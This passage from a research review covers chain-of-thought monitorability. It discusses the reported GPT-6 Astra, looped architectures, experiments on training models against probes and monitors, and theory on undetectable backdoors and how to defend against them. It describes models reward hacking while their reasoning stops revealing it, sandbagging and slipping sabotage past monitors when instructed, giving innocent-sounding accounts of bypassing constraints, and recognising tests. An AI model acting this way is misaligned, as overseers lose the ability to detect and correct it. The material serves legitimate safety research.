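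The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it saw only the chain of thought, and it generally did worse when it saw the full record. It did better when it saw only actions, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. Other parts of that improvement are less meaningful. In one test, Astra scored better only because it was worse than Sol at hiding a leak of confidential figures.

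Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often nearly empty, and they frequently lacked the evidence the monitor needed. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought that were matched in length. But on a test with health questions, a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that opinion. A gap also remained on a test of destructive actions. Having Astra write more would probably not fix these cases.

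Astra's wording was also sometimes less revealing. On impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described its workaround as a normal way to organise the code. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate, but a misleadingly innocent description can be as much of a problem for a monitor as a missing one.

OpenAI also prevented the models from reasoning in text at all. Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models, including some that require an immediate numerical answer, so the model cannot write its working in the answer instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

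Astra also had much more control over its own reasoning text than earlier models. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed rules about the text 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The March study found that reinforcement learning reduced this control, but Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant training pressure acted directly on the chain of thought.

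When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. A specialised monitor that had access to the full record and was set to allow many false alarms caught nearly all of the sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. The danger may therefore be mostly limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning, although there are now more of them.

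OpenAI released the model anyway, because its tests indicated that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). This is encouraging, but a model that is harder to monitor might also receive fewer flags. That is less likely to explain the whole difference, because Astra scored better with actions alone. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. Astra still did better without those cases, but OpenAI identified them by reading the chain of thought, so it could not exclude cases in which a model recognised the test without writing that it had.

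### The dispute over Astra's architecture

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if The Information's report was true, it might describe the worst development for AI safety to date. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He also warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

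OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is less monitorable, can do more without written reasoning and has more control over the text. The claim that it uses recurrent depth still rests on one anonymous source. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny it, and that OpenAI referred further questions to Pachocki's statement. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputes the report and says that Astra's thinking has not moved into a hidden layer and that the company did not intentionally make the model write out less of its reasoning. These statements could all be true of a looped model, since a company can use looping without intending to hide anything.

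Pachocki's figure also does not settle whether Astra uses looping, because a model that runs 60 layers twice is within a factor of two of a model that runs them once. If the figure is accurate and covers everything Astra does between written tokens, it rules out long chains of hidden reasoning like the third design in the table above, and in that sense Astra is not a neuralese model.

But a factor of two is not trivial. Developers have made models more capable mainly by letting them write more, and the depth of open models has grown little in recent years. Redwood Research estimates that doubling depth through looping would equal years of progress at the usual rate. Some critics also think that, however small the increase in depth, companies should never weaken readable reasoning to improve performance, because once one company does so, others will find it easier to follow.

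OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the rise in Astra's control over its chain of thought. This leaves open whether architecture contributed to what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the denial more broadly and finds it alarming, because if capability alone is responsible, each better model will be harder to monitor. He adds that pretraining data may now include many descriptions of companies monitoring chains of thought, a possible cause that he says OpenAI had not considered.

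GPT-6 Astra may also write less because it is more capable. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions the link between looping and hidden reasoning, arguing that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and so needs less rough work. In the GPT-5.6 family, Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but nobody concludes from this that Sol is less interpretable.

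This could account for much of the difference in length, but it does not explain the health questions, where Astra's longer reasoning still did not show what had changed the answer. A shorter chain of thought also gives a monitor less to examine, even if it is short for a harmless reason. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear and thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly, which seems fair. Outsiders would need to compare looped and unlooped versions of the same model to say more, and only OpenAI could build them from Astra.

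### Better prediction, less writing

In November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a broader study of how developers' choices affect monitorability. It examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models. It used two indirect measures: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the text of one.

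Models with lower perplexity after pretraining could do more without writing. Perplexity is a way of expressing the loss L from pretraining:

perplexity = e^L

A loss of 1.1 gives a perplexity of about 3, which means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among three equally likely ones. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2. Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over the text. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but based on them they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

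The perplexity finding is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to get transparency by default. By lowering the loss, pretraining gave models the human language that makes their reasoning readable. Lowering the loss further seems to reduce how much of that reasoning they need to write. This can happen without any developer adopting a strange architecture or rewarding a model for secrecy.

A developer can decline to use looping, but almost everyone who trains a language model wants it to predict text better, so this effect is harder to avoid. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and that looping can add to this ability. This is a correlation, and models with lower perplexity often differ from others in size, data and architecture too. A model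 that can work without writing out its reasoning also doesn't always do so. OpenAI's tests of Astra are more direct evidence, because they show what a monitor missed when Astra was free to write.

Anthropic found that, like Astra, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, solves more without written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's tests of models before release. The institute had forecast this in May.

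### Testing a new architecture for transparency

Not all unusual architectures reduce transparency. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The same program gave 11,268 steps for Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model that uses a similar number of weights per token. The mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and a much shorter text to process, which probably explains part of the difference, but the design at least does not appear to increase hidden reasoning.

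Text diffusion models are harder to judge. They produce a whole passage at once, rather than one token after another, and revise it over a series of steps, each of which takes the previous draft as input. Their opaque serial depth depends on whether people can read these drafts, which the architecture alone does not determine. The depth is that of a single revision if the drafts are readable, and spans all the revisions otherwise. For a model with 60 layers and 50 revisions, a simple count gives 60 layers between readable points in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

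Google DeepMind researchers audited such a model, the company's own DiffusionGemma, in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026). An audit of this kind tests how transparent a new architecture is instead of assuming that it is as transparent as an ordinary transformer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether an intermediate step is readable. One is to give a monitor that step alone and run monitorability tests like those of Guan and colleagues. The other is to examine what training rewarded, since text that a model learned to write by imitating people is more likely to mean what it appears to mean.

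A chain of thought often sets out an argument in order, whereas a series of drafts might show an answer changing without giving reasons, even if each draft is legible. Opaque serial depth does not measure this difference, so a diffusion model could score as well on it as an ordinary transformer and still be harder to understand.

### Three proposals to preserve readable reasoning

Researchers and companies have suggested that developers disclose the depth of their models, commit to keeping them monitorable enough, or commit to avoiding architectures that reason in activations.

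Redwood Research wants companies to publish how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning and communication, and it has tightened the definition of opaque serial depth so that different companies' figures would be comparable. Under this definition, text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it from material that people can understand. Text does not count if the developer invents new tokens with no human meaning, feeds the model a blend of several tokens, or lets training adjust the tokens as though they were activations.

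Disclosing a model's depth would take little effort. A developer can calculate it from the design before training, and the program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released does this in seconds rather than the hours it takes by hand, though it overestimates depth by about 28%. Disclosure would also leave developers free to build deeper models. A move to long chains of hidden reasoning would be easy to notice, because the disclosed depth would increase by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

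The proposal's main weakness is that disclosing a model's depth doesn't show how well its reasoning can be monitored. Nobody could have inferred from Pachocki's "factor of two", a rough disclosure of Astra's depth, how much monitorability had fallen. Redwood's measure deliberately excludes the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning, even if they make the text illegible, so Redwood presents it as a complement to tests of monitorability. The measure can also be misleadingly high, as it is for the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because it counts long sequences of operations that do very little computation. Redwood considers this a flaw in its definition.

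Companies could disclose results as well as designs. draganover wants leading developers to publish how their models' time horizons without written reasoning vary with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, had already asked developers to report monitorability. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, this reporting takes the form of a filing to the AI Office, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Regulators would then know if monitorability declined, but they and the public might not have a way to reverse it.

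A commitment to an outcome would go further. OpenAI made a version of this commitment in Astra's system card, promising not to accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models' good behaviour extends to new situations. This addresses what people care about and lets engineers choose how to achieve it. They might keep the chain of thought informative, or replace it with probes or with models trained to confess what they have done.

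There is some evidence that developers could recover monitorability after losing it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought C for being informative about the model's output Y. They measure this by mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before one reads the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If an output is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, there is one bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that shows which it will be provides one bit of information, and reasoning that could precede either output provides none. The training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried the training on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons, including training against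 a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. It is not yet known whether the method works on a model like Astra. Reasoning can also predict an output well without having produced it.

When a company promises an outcome, someone has to decide what counts as enough, and OpenAI gave no figure for its limit when it made the promise. Researchers have not settled which tasks a test of monitorability should include or how hard testers should push the model to evade detection, and Astra's results varied greatly between tests. The tests also require a trained model, so a company that misses the target finds out only after paying for the training, when it has a strong reason to interpret the results generously.

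A commitment about architecture avoids these difficulties because it applies before training begins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures to keep reasoning readable. A rule against passing hidden states from token to token would be fairly easy to state, and an inspector with access to the design could check it without running tests. If the leading companies all accepted the rule, none of them would lose business to a rival that had given up readable text.

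Limiting a model's depth reduces its performance. Vegesna and Dahal (2026) argue in *Computational depth is all you need* that developers have neglected depth. Leading models have about 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years earlier, while the amount of reasoning models do in text has grown about 10,000-fold. In their experiments, greater depth made training 1.6 times as efficient at a small scale, and they project a factor of 3.1 at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is a million times the scale they tested, and Q Labs, the company behind the projection, is promoting deeper networks. But even a much smaller gain would tempt a developer that spends billions on computing.

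Deciding where such a rule should begin is also difficult. A ban on all looping would forbid running 60 layers twice but permit 120 separate layers, which have the same opaque serial depth. A cap on depth would treat the two equally. A ban on only long latent reasoning would guard against the largest losses, but if Pachocki's figure is right, it would have allowed OpenAI to build Astra as it did. None of these rules would stop models from needing less written reasoning as their pretraining improves.

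## Experiments and proofs on hiding what a network computes

GPT-6 Astra apparently became harder to monitor without any direct training pressure on its reasoning. Rewarding a model for evading detection can reduce transparency more directly. Since 2025, researchers have tested when training makes models less transparent. Theorists have studied how much of a network's computation could be hidden in principle, and what a defender could do about it.

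### Training against a monitor

A developer who can detect cheating may want to penalise the model whenever the detector flags it. OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker tried this in March 2025, using a monitor that read the chain of thought. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Such penalties can also fail to stop the cheating itself, according to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). The developer is then worse off, because the model still cheats but its reasoning no longer reveals the cheating.

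Cundy and Gleave examined the incentives in a simpler setting, where a lie is an answer that contradicts facts in the prompt. They trained a probe on 5% of a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. This imitates a reviewer who prefers a pleasing lie unless something exposes it. If the detector catches a fraction p of lies, the average lie earns

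2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

This is less than 1 once p exceeds one third, so a detector that catches half of all lies should make honesty score higher than lying. But the calculation assumes that the model can't choose which lies to tell. If the model finds a kind of lie that the detector always misses, it earns 2 points each time it tells one.

Whether the model found such lies depended largely on the training method. In GRPO, the model generates its own answers and can discover undetected lies by trial and error. Some models trained this way deceived in more than 85% of their answers. In DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of answers and has less opportunity to explore, and deception stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. GRPO also produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. All the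 models had some earlier training in honesty, which may have helped.

Wong and colleagues looked more closely at how monitors fail by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass the tests without solving the problem. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors were a probe on its activations and a larger language model that judged its output. All ten training runs without a monitor ended in cheating, as did most of the runs with a penalty from either monitor.

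The monitors were accurate before training, so the researchers compared them with artificial monitors, which they made by randomly flipping some of the true labels. An artificial monitor that was wrong 10% or even 30% of the time did at least as well as the real ones.

The rewards help explain this. A program scored 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. If a monitor caught 90% of cheating, a cheating program averaged 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and drew a false alarm 10% of the time, so it averaged 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Honest attempts keep this advantage when the monitor's mistakes are random, because the model has no pattern to learn. But a real monitor makes systematic mistakes, and a model that learns to exploit them can reduce the share of cheating the monitor catches.

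When the monitor was a probe, the model evaded it in two stages. It first found outputs that the probe already misjudged. After cheating had become common, the model's activations also shifted, so the probe scored the same text an average of 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than it would have with the original model's activations. The second stage is more worrying because it may also disrupt other tools that read activations, and nothing in the output shows that it has happened.

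The evasion also worked against monitors that weren't used in training. In three runs that used the language-model judge in training, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. So a developer can't assume that a second monitor kept in reserve will still work, at least if it resembles the first.

Some design choices helped. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, even though all had performed similarly beforehand. Giving the model easier problems reduced the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating from 100% to 60%, probably because honest attempts succeeded more often. Small or infrequent penalties had little effect, while large ones encouraged evasion. With the harshest penalties, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them prevented the shift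 in activations, although the model could still cheat in ways the probe had never detected.

The researchers then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, a medical chatbot could earn points by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the other, a model that wrote biographies could earn points by inventing details.

| Task | Monitor | Effect of a simple penalty | Change in cheating with the improved design |
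|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | None | −22.4 percentage points |
| Medical chat | Language model | Some reduction | −23.2 percentage points |
| Biographies | Probe | None | −9 percentage points |
| Biographies | Language model | None | −86.2 percentage points |

In medical chat, both improved monitors reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe for biographies did poorly because it caught only about 30% of the fabrications that emerged during training, compared with 68% on the data used to build it. These results come from one small model and known loopholes, and preventing cheating is harder when the developer doesn't know what the model will learn to exploit.

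### Probes that still work after training

Training against a probe may be safer if the probe changes along with the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, compares fixed probes with ones that the researchers kept updating. A simple probe gives each activation vector h a score

z = w · h + b

where a positive score indicates the unwanted property. Training then adds a loss of max(0, 1 + z). A score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, and a score of −1 or less adds nothing. A second term discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

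With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero, but the model kept complying with harmful requests. Its activations had moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but its behavior had changed little. When the researchers updated the probe after each change to the model, harmful compliance fell substantially. A separate experiment tested whether a model under pressure would contradict its own stated beliefs. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and it kept its general abilities.

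The property also remained detectable. The researchers trained new probes on the finished models, and these probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen dishonest example than to a randomly chosen honest one. These scores are good evidence that the models still represented dishonesty in a form that a simple probe could find. But the researchers tested the probes on examples like those used to train them, which is easier than catching a new kind of lie that the model chose to tell.

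A stranger side effect of the harmfulness experiments was that the models almost never refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and others produced disrupted text. The probe penalised signs of harmfulness in the activations but did not indicate what a good answer would be.

Another approach is to read activations that training can't change. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, rewarded a model for retracting or correcting its own false claims. Their reward probes read the original model's activations as it processed text written by the model in training, so the model in training could affect its score only by changing what it wrote. The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer false claims. The rest came from corrections it made when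 probes flagged a claim, so the result depends on keeping the probes running after training.

*Drop the Act* (2026) reports that a fixed probe kept working when researchers used it in training to discourage reasoning that a model continues for show after it has settled on an answer. On one coding benchmark, the amount of such reasoning fell, and the probe separated it perfectly from genuine reasoning throughout training (AUROC 1.000).

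How well a property can still be detected after training seems to depend on the property and the training method. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that retrained probes consistently regained high accuracy. With DPO, using a probe as the training signal preserved detectability much better than using an ordinary classifier. Developers therefore can't protect their probes just by leaving them out of training.

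The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work in which a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even though its score affected the reward, as long as the training algorithm didn't calculate how to change the model's activations to lower that score. Wong and colleagues' training didn't calculate this either, but they still saw activations shift. Taufeeque and colleagues' results suggest that some properties are easier to recover than others. After reinforcement learning, a new probe trained on code could still distinguish cheating from honest work, but new probes for deception in general did much worse. This matters for safety because developers may not know in advance which kind of deception to look for.

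### Whether developers should train on a model's internals

Many AI safety researchers oppose any use of interpretability tools in training. Zvi Mowshowitz has called the practice "the most forbidden technique". Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the usual reason in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If a tool were used in training, a good result from it would no longer be independent evidence about the model, just as a chain of thought trained to look safe is not. A similar worry applies to the labelled concepts that Madsen and colleagues built into a language model.

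Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that the objection is too broad. All training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to accept this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may also be easier to specify internally. Training tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss, so if good behaviour is nearly as easy to learn as evading a probe, the probe may need to be only moderately robust for training to favour good behaviour.

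In the discussion that followed, critics replied that developers need some detector that is kept out of training. They also worried that companies would adopt a useful technique unless someone had already shown that it caused obfuscation. Nanda answered that researchers can study model internals with many tools, and that making one unreliable need not make the rest unreliable. This is plausible, but in Nanda's later work with Wong and Engels, accuracy fell for all the judges, which shows that having several tools isn't enough if they share the same weaknesses.

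Nanda was particularly concerned about regularly retraining a probe during training, because this pressures the model to stop representing the property in any form a probe can read. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers did something very similar and got the opposite result. They used models of 7 to 14 billion weights and limited training, so the concern could still prove right under stronger pressure.

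*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts the standard objection for today's language models but describes a design that might avoid it. A system could keep its beliefs and desires in separate parts. An interpretability tool would read the beliefs, but the resulting reward would update only the desires, so training would not directly push the beliefs into a form the tool couldn't read. Byrnes concedes that the system might still, by chance, deceive without being detected and then learn to do it again. Language models don't have this separation, so someone would have to design it in.

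Companies are interested in this work too. Prasad and colleagues work for Goodfire, whose *intentional design* compares ordinary training to a machine that runs without feedback and argues that developers should use interpretability to steer training as it happens. If this kind of steering becomes common, developers will need to decide in advance which evidence to keep out of training.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

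In these experiments, researchers usually knew what the model might be hiding. Theorists have studied a harder case, in which someone deliberately hides a behaviour and the defender doesn't know what it is or whether it exists. They usually model the hidden behaviour as a backdoor with a secret trigger.

Most of the results depend on a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain problem. Everyday encryption relies on such assumptions too. Some results also use program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but people can't work out how. A precise version, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient observer can tell which one was obfuscated.

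In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard hardness assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier for a client can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. In some cases, this holds even if the client has the weights and the training data.

The version in which the client sees everything covers two kinds of model, both much simpler than a language model. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other assumes the same of an unrelated problem in statistics, so an efficient algorithm for the lattice problems would remove only the first guarantee.

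### A game between an attacker and a defender

A client who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still be able to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a function f from a known class F and a distribution D of inputs.
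2. Chance selects a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger, and must decide which.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including those who know the strategy. The defender can examine the whole function and run it on random inputs. Guessing wins half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 offers no real defence.

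Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions might be interchangeable, and a defender couldn't tell which one had been altered. For the same reason, the trigger must be drawn after the attacker chooses f. An attacker who knew the trigger first could start with a function that already had a backdoor and then remove it.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class is. The standard measure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Consider rules of the form "answer 1 if x is at least t". They can label a single number either way, but they can't give 1 to a smaller number and 0 to a larger one, so d is 1. The best possible confidence is

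max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defence is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

To win, the defender runs the suspicious function on a sample of random inputs, uses the results to predict what a normal function would output on the input in question, and repeats this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the actual output, the defender rejects the input. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably includes no inputs where the attacker changed the output. For d = 100 and ε = one in a million, the proof allows samples of about 200,000 inputs and gives the defender a success rate above 99.8%.

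A rarer backdoor is easier to defend against because, if a function matches a normal one almost everywhere except at the trigger, its answer there is an exception to an otherwise clear pattern. A very flexible class of functions allows many such exceptions. Large neural networks are extremely flexible, so this result guarantees a defence only against extraordinarily rare triggers. The general strategy also takes exponential time.

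Christiano and colleagues then consider defenders with realistic computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from examples, an efficient defence exists, because the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions. They also prove that the reverse is false in a theoretical model where programs can consult a random function, since some classes in that model can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

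Their main negative result concerns the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which includes obfuscated programs. If one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every attacker in this class.

Decision trees are a much easier case. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer at a leaf. When all inputs are equally likely, the chance that an input reaches a particular leaf 30 questions deep is 1 in 2³⁰. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that an input reaches a leaf at least that deep is less than one in a million.

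Suppose the original and altered trees disagree on at most 1 in 2⁶⁰ inputs. The trigger reaches a leaf in each tree, and the trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. If the leaves are at depths a and b, those inputs make up at least 1 in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ of all inputs. So a + b must be at least 60, and one of the leaves must be at least 30 questions deep. The trigger was chosen at random after the original tree, so it almost certainly reaches a shallow leaf there, which puts the deep leaf in the altered tree. The defender only has to count the questions on the input's path through the altered tree and reject the input if there are too many.

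This defence takes no more time than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it examines how the tree reached its answer. It is a small argument for interpretability research, since examining the mechanism is faster than learning the function from examples. Finding similar defences for other classes is harder. The paper includes a backdoored formula, built from simple logical operations, in which every part behaves normally on its own. This is a problem for one natural defence, which is to look for unusual patterns of activity inside the formula.

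### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not have to detect a backdoor to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

Their approach comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 30 + 45, a user can pick a random number, say 17, and have the program compute 30 + 17, then 45 − 17, and then the sum of the two results. All three answers are right (47, 28 and 75) about 0.85³ = 61% of the time, so the user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result. An attacker who corrupted only the answer to 30 + 45 would gain nothing, because the user almost never enters that sum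 directly.

The same idea works for a machine learning model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to clean a single prediction when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. The defender queries the model on random inputs whose correct answers together determine the answer for the input of interest. They also show how to build an entire clean model for some yes-or-no functions, including ones that depend on only a few of their inputs. Neither method requires the defender to look inside the suspicious model.

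Success means that the result is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. It doesn't have to be correct on every input. The two defences from 2024 therefore make different promises under different conditions:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the trigger arises | By chance | The attacker chooses it |
| Who chooses the input distribution | The attacker | Nature |
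| What the defender can see | The whole function | Only its answers |
| What the defender achieves | Recognises the trigger | Gets an answer that the backdoor doesn't affect |

The second approach is difficult to apply to language models because it assumes that the correct output is close to a polynomial in the input. This isn't known to be true of the correct response to a request for legal advice or a computer program. There is also no obvious way to break such a request into random questions whose answers determine the right response. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice, but they do establish that an undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed.

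### From possible to likely

The impossibility results show that a network could hide a computation from every efficient inspector. Some people conclude from them that capable models will do so. Three common replies each answer part of this argument.

One argument is that a network has to contain the means to decode any information it uses. Any secret that influences a model's behaviour must therefore leave something to find in its weights or activations. This fits the probe experiments, in which a model's activations often changed so that an old probe could no longer read them but a new one could. But people may not be able to find the decoder. An obfuscated program contains everything needed to run it and is still hard to analyse. A system can also recognise a secret trigger without containing the information needed to produce one.

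Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, strengthens the reply for an important type of attack, in which the attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers affects training only through the labels on poisoned examples. Let S be those labelled examples, and let B report whether the finished model's backdoor fires on an input x. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a copy of the rule, learned from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule about equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found that attack and recovery succeeded together when the rule was learnable and both stayed at chance when it wasn't.

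The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be difficult if the trigger is rare. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the randomness used in training, or choose training inputs to suit their secret, so it doesn't apply to the undetectable backdoors of 2022.

Another reply is that the proofs concern worst cases. The result about circuits shows that no efficient defence works for all of them, but it doesn't show how common the difficult ones are. Decision trees, for example, are a natural class that is easy to defend. This is a good answer to the claim that trained networks must be impossible to understand, but a developer who wants a guarantee about a particular model would still have to show that it isn't one of the difficult cases. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether an efficient defence existed even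 for circuits with very few layers.

The third reply is that ordinary training does not deliberately hide what a network computes. Christiano and colleagues agree that it is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation used in their proof, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated informally, by being very hard to reverse-engineer. Superposition already makes networks somewhat harder to reverse-engineer, without any pressure to hide. Penalising a model whenever a monitor flags it adds such pressure, and the models of Wong and colleagues learned to evade their monitors without being instructed to. New probes succeeded after training, which suggests that this evasion is still far from cryptographic obfuscation.

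The reply also doesn't apply to a dishonest supplier or an intruder who can alter the weights, because both are deliberate adversaries. Someone who downloads a model from an untrusted source has more reason to worry about the theorems than a developer who trained their own. The developer has the training data and can keep a record of training, which may make hidden behaviour much easier to find. Even in the proof that circuits can't be defended, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the function could easily identify the trigger.

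## A medical triage experiment: errors that could be seen but not corrected

The models that learned to evade monitors had an incentive to become harder to read, but a model can also be hard to correct when its activations are easy to read. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found clear signs of medical danger in a language model's activations, even when its written answer missed it. They then edited the activations to correct the answers, but most of the errors remained.

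### The task

The researchers used 400 short messages about patients. A physician wrote 200 of them, and the other 200 were real messages from Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged whether each message contained a hazard that called for action, such as an allergic reaction, a dangerous drug interaction or a risk of suicide. They found hazards in 144 messages and judged the other 256 benign.

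The main model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary open model from Alibaba. It read each message and wrote a recommendation in its own words. A program counted a hazard as detected if the recommendation contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases (16%).

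The list left out many reasonable answers, including phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which Qwen often wrote. A refined list raised the detection rate to 73%, so about half of the 79 apparent misses may not have been misses. The hazards also included 21 privacy problems, which a sensible answer might handle without using any of the listed phrases. Even with the refined list, Qwen missed 39 hazards.

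### What the probe found

To build a probe, the researchers ran each message through Qwen and averaged the activations across the message's tokens. This gave them 3,584 numbers per message at each of the model's 28 layers. They fitted a simple weighted-sum probe on four fifths of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every case had been used for testing.

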